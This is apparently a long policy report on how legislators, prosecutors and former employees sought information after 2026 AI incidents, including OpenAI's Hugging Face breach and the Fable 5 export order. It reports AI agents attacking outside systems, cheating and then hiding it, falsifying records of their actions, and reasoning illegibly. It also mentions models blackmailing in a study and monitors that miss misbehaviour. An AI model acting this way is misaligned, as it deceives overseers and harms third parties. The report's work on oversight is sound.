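OpenAI responded publicly that it had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley had already read that report, and most of the questions were about what it left out.

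Two Democratic senators wrote to Altman at about the same time. Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have access to information about OpenAI's models. Richard Blumenthal gave Altman until 24 September to answer questions about earlier escapes and the limits on outside investigators, according to TechSpot. Blumenthal also asked whether changes to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, had made its behaviour harder to monitor.

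### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing a day before OpenAI's written answers were due. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to the hearing. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of Congress, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The short notice is a fair excuse for missing one hearing, but the meetings are a poor substitute for it because they are private and nobody is under oath.

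The day before the hearing, AI executives met President Trump and Speaker Johnson behind closed doors at the White House. They signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal told the hearing that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Five witnesses testified under oath, none of whom worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo was a former OpenAI researcher. The others were a law professor, an industrial security specialist and the heads of two organisations that test models, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Senators spent much of the hearing discussing whether developers should pay for the damage their agents do, as Hawley wants the law to require, and whether regulation would help China catch up.

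Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress may never hear about many incidents. The companies had reported the July incidents themselves, so senators had no way to estimate how many others there were. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline, or whether a subpoena followed.

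### What METR could see

In written evidence, Painter called it critical that policymakers have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have been observed to do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Painter was well placed to supply some because OpenAI had let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days, and METR had taken no payment.

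Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. The outside investigation revealed the scale of the agents' activity, which OpenAI's first disclosures had given little idea of.

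But the investigators concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier activity in May or how OpenAI had responded, and they did not establish when OpenAI first knew. According to Casar, they had not seen everything the models wrote. They had also warned that their AI-assisted analysis might contain errors. Painter could tell senators a good deal about what the agents had done, but METR had not investigated Hawley's main accusation, that OpenAI knew and carried on.

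The logs that lawmakers wanted would not answer all their questions. Agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR considered this small in scale. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways that humans could not interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language they could not fully follow. A committee that obtained the logs would need specialists to read them, and those specialists might disagree about what the logs meant.

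Painter also told senators that agents work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter urged companies and the federal government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents did something unwanted. The information about safeguards would be the most useful for judging a release, because a legislature needs to know how often a company's monitors miss bad behaviour to decide how far to trust a report that they found none.

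METR, which has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. At OpenAI, investigators could not query the main model.

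METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's, which is much more than six days of access. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A committee should give more weight to a short investigation by people who took no money than to a long one by a business partner, at least until the partner has published something that embarrasses its client.

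Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI think Congress should create a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. As far as they knew in September, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. With such a body, Congress would not need to find its own experts after each incident, and investigators could publish what went wrong while keeping dangerous details confidential.

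### Subpoenas, contempt and January 2027

Hawley had more power than Casar, but he could not issue a subpoena alone. Most House committee chairs can, but only two Senate chairs can do so without the senior minority member's consent, and Hawley is neither of them. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) shows that Rand Paul chairs the full committee. Hawley does not chair its investigations subcommittee either, so he would probably have needed Kim's agreement or Paul's help. Kim's agreement does not look hard to get, since Kim had told the hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments.

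Defying a subpoena is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. But even if the full House or Senate votes to hold a company in contempt, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, can decline to prosecute. In theory, each chamber can also detain a witness itself, though neither has done so since the 1930s.

A lawsuit puts more pressure on a company, because a judge can penalise it until it complies, but lawsuits are slow. In October 2015 the Senate's investigations subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, about how the site screened adverts for sex trafficking. He refused to comply, and the following March the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court. A judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena, and an AI developer could release several models in that time.

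Few large companies would want to fight a subpoena, so the threat of one often gets results by itself. Casar's letters carried no such threat, but Democrats won both chambers in November, and from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the information that OpenAI and Anthropic left out in August. Casar sits on the House oversight committee and would still need its chair to act, but his letters already list what to demand. A chair could start with the record of the models' risk classification and the cases of disconnected monitoring.

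In the Senate, Hawley will lose the chair, and OpenAI will be no more obliged to answer Hawley's future letters than it was to answer Casar's. The subcommittee's next chair can drop the inquiry or continue it. Blumenthal chaired the investigations subcommittee the last time Democrats held the Senate. If Blumenthal gets that post back, Blumenthal could issue a subpoena for answers to the September questions about Astra without any Republican's consent.

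Soon after the July disclosures, dozens of public interest groups and academics called for a congressional inquiry. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* said Republicans might not agree, but that the letter could preview what Democrats would pursue if they won a chamber. President Trump could veto a bill but not a subpoena. He will still control the Justice Department, though, so a Democratic committee chair should plan on going to court if a company refuses to comply.

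### New York and California

In October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google under oath, which the Senate subcommittee had not done. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen.

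It was a good question because a company could answer it yes or no. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. OpenAI could keep this promise and still release a model that had failed an outside evaluation. The same was true of a similar assurance MPs heard that month. Dwyer added that OpenAI had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again.

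The council also asked about putting numbers on the risks. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company had worked on this for four years and published its views on how likely some threats were. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta did not want to be imprecise. Friend's answer probably describes the field most accurately. If she is right, a company that says a model's risk is acceptably low is relying heavily on judgement.

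The oath made little difference to answers like these, because it is very hard to prove that somebody lied about a future intention or an opinion on risk. The council would have got more from the oath by asking for facts, such as whether each company had ever released a model that failed one of its own tests, and which one.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers. A month after announcing a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. It covers cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, according to the California Department of Justice. OpenAI chose which of Casar's questions to answer, but it can't do that with the subpoena unless it persuades a court to narrow it. Fifteen Republican attorneys general from other states had already demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident,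 which makes it riskier for the company to delete them.

Bonta's investigators may therefore be the first officials to see what OpenAI left out of its report. But Bonta is a prosecutor investigating whether OpenAI broke Californian law, and a company can obey the law and still make a bad decision about a model. Prosecutors also normally keep such evidence confidential unless they bring a case, so legislators in Sacramento and Washington may wait years to see it, or never see it.

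A private lawsuit might reveal some of this information sooner. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If the court lets the case proceed, the group may obtain internal OpenAI documents, much as Six4Three obtained documents from Facebook. Congress could then subpoena the group for its copies, although subpoenaing OpenAI directly would be simpler.

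## Senators ask the White House how it vets new models

The federal government also holds information about model releases. Its agencies test some models before their public release, and in June 2026 the administration intervened in two launches, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. In the first case it relied on a law Congress had passed, but members of Congress say nobody warned them about the intervention.

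### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, a developer can choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

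The reviews assess models' hacking ability. Trump gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified benchmark for it, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The order also does not require anyone to report to Congress.

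The Congressional Research Service gave members a guide to the order on 9 July, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which identifies gaps they could ask the White House about. It notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the reviews could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. Earlier federal testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

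The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but did not publish it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft in late July and submitted edits. A White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Members of Congress were still asking what the rules were when the three companies proposed changes to how their own models would be tested.

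### The order to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, his administration told Anthropic that it needed a licence. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been public for two days when Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards. Jassy was reportedly answering a request for feedback. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met to discuss the model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily.

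On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The administration did not publish its evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The method had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according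 to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the letter's signatories may not have seen the government's evidence.

Officials gave their side mostly through anonymous remarks. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". These complaints about Anthropic's behaviour would not help a legislator work out how dangerous Fable 5 was.

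A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, a committee would want to know whether the government's testers had found the weakness. If they found it and thought it minor, officials changed their minds within days, but if the testers missed it, Congress has reason to doubt the tests that the new framework depends on.

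Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. He cited a rule about exports that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, he threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported the military intelligence risk as his reason. Both accounts can be true because Lutnick named a type of risk but gave no facts to show that these models posed it.

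Lawyers disagreed about whether he had the power. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model itself, and that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a foreign rival might copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. One company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

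Democrats and Republicans told Politico that nobody had informed them of the decision beforehand, according to Omni's Swedish summary, *Anthropicbråk blåser liv i kongressens AI-debatt*. They could not read Lutnick's letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports (records of attempts to break the safeguards) behind the decision, and say who prepared them. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what the results were. This was the best question, because the answer would have tested Anthropic's main defence. They wanted a reply by 26 June, but it is unclear whether Lutnick sent one.

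On 30 June the department lifted the controls. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. "Coordinate" could mean anything from telling the government about a release to letting it block one. Congress has good reason to ask which, because a company that makes such a promise after a threat of prosecution may in effect have accepted the licensing that Trump's order disclaimed.

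### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. Gioino describes this as a request to restrict the model to vetted partners. Even less is known about this case than about Anthropic's.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the administration did | Issued a written order | Made a request |
| Evidence | A jailbreak, described to Anthropic verbally | None made public |
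| Legal authority | Export control law, cited in a leaked letter | None known |
| Officials | Lutnick signed; Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles took part | Not named |
| What Congress heard beforehand | Nothing, according to members Politico spoke to | Nothing, as far as is known |

An informal request is much harder for Congress to scrutinise than an order, because there may be no document to demand and no decision to challenge in court. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's concern, or because its main competitor had just lost its best models for two weeks.

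### The five senators' letter

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross. They asked nine questions and requested a reply within 30 days, according to the text from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

The senators asked what standards the administration applied, which agencies and officials made the decisions, whether outside experts could take part, and how a company could contest a restriction. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

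The seventh question was the most useful for the OpenAI case. The senators asked what legal authority the administration had for telling a company, even informally, to change a model, particularly if it raised the possibility of export controls. They also asked how officials recorded such demands. Without records, a later committee would have to rely on participants' memories.

The senators argued that because Congress had delegated the export control power to the executive, the executive had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used that power. This argument is strong when applied to the Anthropic order. But unlike the House members, the senators did not ask for any model's test results. Even with full answers to all nine questions, they would have learned how the administration makes its decisions but been unable to judge whether it was right about Fable 5.

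It is unclear whether any of the six officials replied to the August letter. On 9 September, about a week after the deadline, 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework and give policymakers in Congress full access to it, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that on 6 October two other Democratic senators asked officials about industry's influence on the framework, which was still unreleased.

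Only a Republican chair could call the officials to a hearing. On 8 June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had already asked its chair to hold a hearing on AI policy with Bessent and Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Four days later, both men were involved in the Anthropic order.

Warren had another option under the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the senior minority member of a committee that oversees export controls, such as the Banking Committee, request information the department has obtained under the Act. That should cover what Anthropic submitted to get the controls lifted, but probably not the advice officials gave Lutnick.

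### Secrecy and unpredictability

The order suggests some reasons for secrecy. It classifies the benchmark and promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. A published benchmark could show foreign agencies what the NSA looks for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The organisations that wrote to Trump accepted that he might need to withhold some parts. But none of this explains why the administration could not publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal.

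Officials may also like the leverage, because a company that does not know what will trigger export controls has more reason to do what officials ask. In October Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, argued that the controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

The senators replied that this unpredictability harms American companies. They argued that customers who fear losing a US model overnight may choose a Chinese one, and that developers may delay their launches. As evidence, they wrote that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. Share prices can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of what customers did. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's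 "helter-skelter approach" made things worse. He added that China might also cut off foreign users.

The economic argument may still have been shrewd, because Republicans who dislike regulation also dislike surprises for business. But it mainly supports publishing the rules, and the administration could publish clear rules while still keeping its evidence on each model from Congress.

### What a secret briefing allows

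The five senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The House members had suggested a classified roundtable. These offers made it harder for the administration to cite national security as a reason not to answer at all.

In a secret session, officials could demonstrate the jailbreak and show senators the benchmark scores and the threshold. Senators could then check whether the officials' public statements were fair, draft better laws, or try to cut the funding of a programme that worried them. Warner was particularly well placed to do this because he was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which has secure rooms and staff with security clearances.

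But the senators could not repeat what they had heard. A senator who concluded that the Fable 5 jailbreak was trivial could not tell the public why, or ask an outside expert to check. Officials would also choose what to show the senators. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, who then held Warner's current post, received a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance programme that the public learned about from the New York Times more than two years later. After the briefing, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not fully evaluate the programme without consulting staff. A senator reviewing a model's test results without staff would have much the same difficulty.

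A classified briefing can make it harder for legislators to speak publicly, because they must then avoid confirming secrets they could previously have guessed at. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and the Senate has a procedure for releasing classified material over the president's objection. Senators are very reluctant to use either. They would do better to insist that officials put as much as possible in the unclassified answer.

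### The "morally binding" pledge

On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed a pledge titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories included Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Trump called the pledge "morally binding" only when a reporter asked whether it was binding, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

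Each company promised four layers of checks, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team will make sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive reports from all of them. The design is reasonable, and the outside audit could answer many of the questions legislators have been asking.

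However, the companies choose their own auditors, don't have to publish the findings and face no stated penalty for breaking the promise, according to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*. The findings go to the company's board, and Congress has no right to see them. Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Speaker Johnson has called for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory safeguards.

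The pledge could still help Congress obtain reports on the companies' safety controls, though its signatories may not have intended that. If the companies keep their word, each will hold written reports on whether its controls work, addressed to a named committee of its board. From January, a Democratic committee chair could subpoena those reports without guessing what documents exist. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to make the four steps law, so a bill could require companies to send the auditors' reports to Congress.

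### What Congress can find out for itself

The most powerful of Congress's own research bodies is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. It has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them. It also takes requests from committees' senior minority members, so Democrats did not need a Republican chair's permission to ask for an audit of the Anthropic order. GAO could compare the Commerce Department's files on Anthropic and OpenAI and report whether officials had applied the same standard to both.

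GAO tried something similar in 2001, when two senior House Democrats, then in the minority, asked it to find out which industry figures had met Vice President Cheney's energy task force. The White House refused to hand over the records, GAO sued, and a judge dismissed the case in 2002. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue, but GAO still cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The NSA's role in the framework could therefore be the hardest part to audit. GAO audits also often take a year or more.

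The Congressional Research Service works much faster and published its guide to the order within about five weeks. But it relies mainly on public documents. It could tell members that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, but not how the NSA had defined the term.

Congress can also read the publications of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI published joint evaluations with AISI in 2024 and a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's consent to test them and had no confidential information to protect. It has to consider both consent and confidentiality when it tests an unreleased American model. Its publications are therefore likely to be least informative about the models whose release Congress could influence most.

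CAISI's unpublished work would be more useful for the Fable 5 case. The Commerce Department has a testing agreement with Anthropic, so a committee could ask whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before the launch, what it found, and whether Lutnick consulted CAISI before signing the letter. An official could answer the last question yes or no without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

Until 1995 Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, with a staff of about 140 who explained technical subjects to members of both parties. Republicans ended its funding after they won control of Congress, partly because they thought it duplicated other bodies' work. Its reports often took more than a year, so it would have struggled to assess individual models before their release. But in June, when members had to choose between Anthropic's account and the administration's, its staff could have explained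 how much a narrow jailbreak matters. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of this work. Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

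## Employees and former employees as sources

The White House and the developers left many of Congress's questions unanswered in 2026, but some of the people who had built and tested the models were more willing to talk.

### What an insider can add

A system card lists the tests that a developer ran. Employees may also know things that the company has little reason to publish, such as which planned tests the team dropped because the launch was too close, who argued against the release, and whether a manager asked someone to reword a bad result.

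Employees can also tell a committee which records to look for. Saunders (2024), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee that the leaders of the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI had publicly promised that team a fifth of its computing power. Senators could therefore have checked the claim against records of how much computing time the team requested and how much it got.

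*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, among the other witnesses that day. Toner had said a few months earlier that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A legislator could not have learned this from any document OpenAI published at the time.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Scripps News, he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Coxon wrote that AI developers' staff sincerely thought the technology might kill everyone before 2030. The next day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. LBC reports that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best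 but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Within days, MPs asked the Prime Minister about the dangers of AI, and Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence. By 16 September Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*), but he was not on the witness list for the October hearing. Scripps News thought that US lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI that week were partly responding to him. But Senator Hawley said "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry (Business Standard, 2026, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*), and his questions were about the Hugging Face breach.

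Coxon got legislators' attention but gave them little to check. His resignation statement, as reported, consisted of a forecast and a judgement about two companies' motives, rather than records that a committee could subpoena.

### Witnesses in New York and London

Coxon gave more detail on 5 October, when he testified voluntarily to the New York City Council. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the council had subpoenaed two other former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, which it rarely does. On 13 October, Kokotajlo appeared before the Commons business committee with Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports what Kokotajlo and Adler told MPs.

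| Witness | Left | First-hand account | Opinion or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Spent his last months trying to "automate" himself; AI writes most of the code and people "do not check it that carefully anymore" | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI |
| Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Proposed limits on a Pentagon contract, which Google signed before executives had finished evaluating them | Roughly a one in three chance of an AI takeover |
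| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public; the company kept some research and forecasts from publication | The industry's tolerance of risk is "catastrophically high" |
| Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | Met resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous" | The culture may have changed since |

The newspapers mostly quoted the forecasts, but legislators can do more with the first-hand accounts. Turner's was the most useful. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures, and that Hassabis had passed them to two policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Larter represented Google DeepMind before MPs the following week. The MPs could have asked him what he did with the 25 pages and whether he had written anything about them. Turner's complaint was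 about a military contract, not a model launch, but an employee could describe a launch in the same way, by saying who sent which document to whom.

Former employees also comment on events that happened after they left. Kokotajlo told the New York council that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". He had left OpenAI two years before the incident, so he presumably knew this from published accounts, which any other expert could also read. A former OpenAI researcher also told MPs that an Anthropic employee saw a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity, which was a guess reported second-hand.

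Lynch and Irving got less press coverage. Lynch was lead author on a 2025 Anthropic study in which models used blackmail in a simulated office. He seems to have been the panel's link to that company, though it is unclear when he stopped working with it. Irving left OpenAI in 2019 and Google DeepMind in about 2024, before becoming chief scientist of AISI. He may have been the best placed of the four to help MPs, because he had probably seen how developers responded when AISI told them about a weakness. Ministers had repeatedly declined to share that information, and Irving may not have been free to share it either.

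According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee reported in November that former employees had described commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee counted weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator,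 and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. A committee would need the messages, the policy and OpenAI's agreement with METR to judge the case. METR should have its own copies of the messages and the agreement, so the committee could request those from METR as well as from OpenAI. If a confidentiality clause stood in the way, the committee could issue METR a friendly subpoena.

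Legislators have a reason to care about this beyond fairness to three employees. The Senate learned much of what it knows about the Hugging Face incident from METR, which depends on OpenAI's staff to explain what it is examining. If those staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly, METR's next report will be less useful to Congress.

New York's council did raise the subject a few days before OpenAI's announcement, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason. She added that OpenAI had strong internal policies against retaliation, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon appeared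 before MPs four days after the announcement, and they could have asked for a written answer from someone who knew the reason.

### Staff who would not give their names

On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Some employees thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

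Two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one, but a committee can't question people it can't identify. Someone described as "familiar with" a debate may have run the tests or only heard about them from a colleague.

Four senators responded by calling for action. Mark Kelly wanted "independent examiners in these companies, now", Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until next year, Chris Van Hollen said Congress must step up, and Bernie Sanders wanted a pause. In the statements Mills reports, none of them asked either company for evidence. A senator could have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list the models they had finished training but not released, with the safety results for each and any written objections from staff. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to demand such a list. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that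 Senator Ed Markey has joked that someone will need to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas.

### What Frances Haugen brought with her

Before Frances Haugen left her job as a product manager at Facebook in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to the US securities regulator, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, so legislators did not have to rely on her memory when she testified in Washington and London that October.

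According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook published the slides and explained in its notes that the figure covered only girls who had already reported such problems. Senators could see that this correction was fair because they had the slide. Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had no one reporting to her. That would have hurt the credibility of a witness who had brought only her opinions, but the slides were genuine regardless of her rank.

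Few AI employees could safely take internal documents to a legislature. Developers watch closely for leaks, and the files that would show why a company released a model might also contain details that a competitor or an attacker could use. An employee can instead give a committee a document's title and date, so that the committee can order the developer to produce it.

### What keeps employees quiet

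Sarah Wynn-Williams is a former Facebook executive whose memoir makes allegations that Meta disputes. In a lecture in November 2026, she said that parliaments, the press and the law were all "outside the building", while the people who knew were inside and bound by contract. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report of the lecture. Andy Burnham had promised that week to free victims of crime or workplace harassment from non-disclosure agreements. As reported, the promise would not cover an engineer who thinks a company has skipped a safety test.

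The risk of losing money can keep employees silent as effectively as a contract can. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after journalists reported them. But anyone who holds shares in a developer still loses money if their testimony lowers its value.

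Trade secrets law is a further obstacle in the United States. A 2016 federal statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. Releasing a model that the company's own safety team considers dangerous can be legal, so an employee who discloses trade secrets to report it may not be protected.

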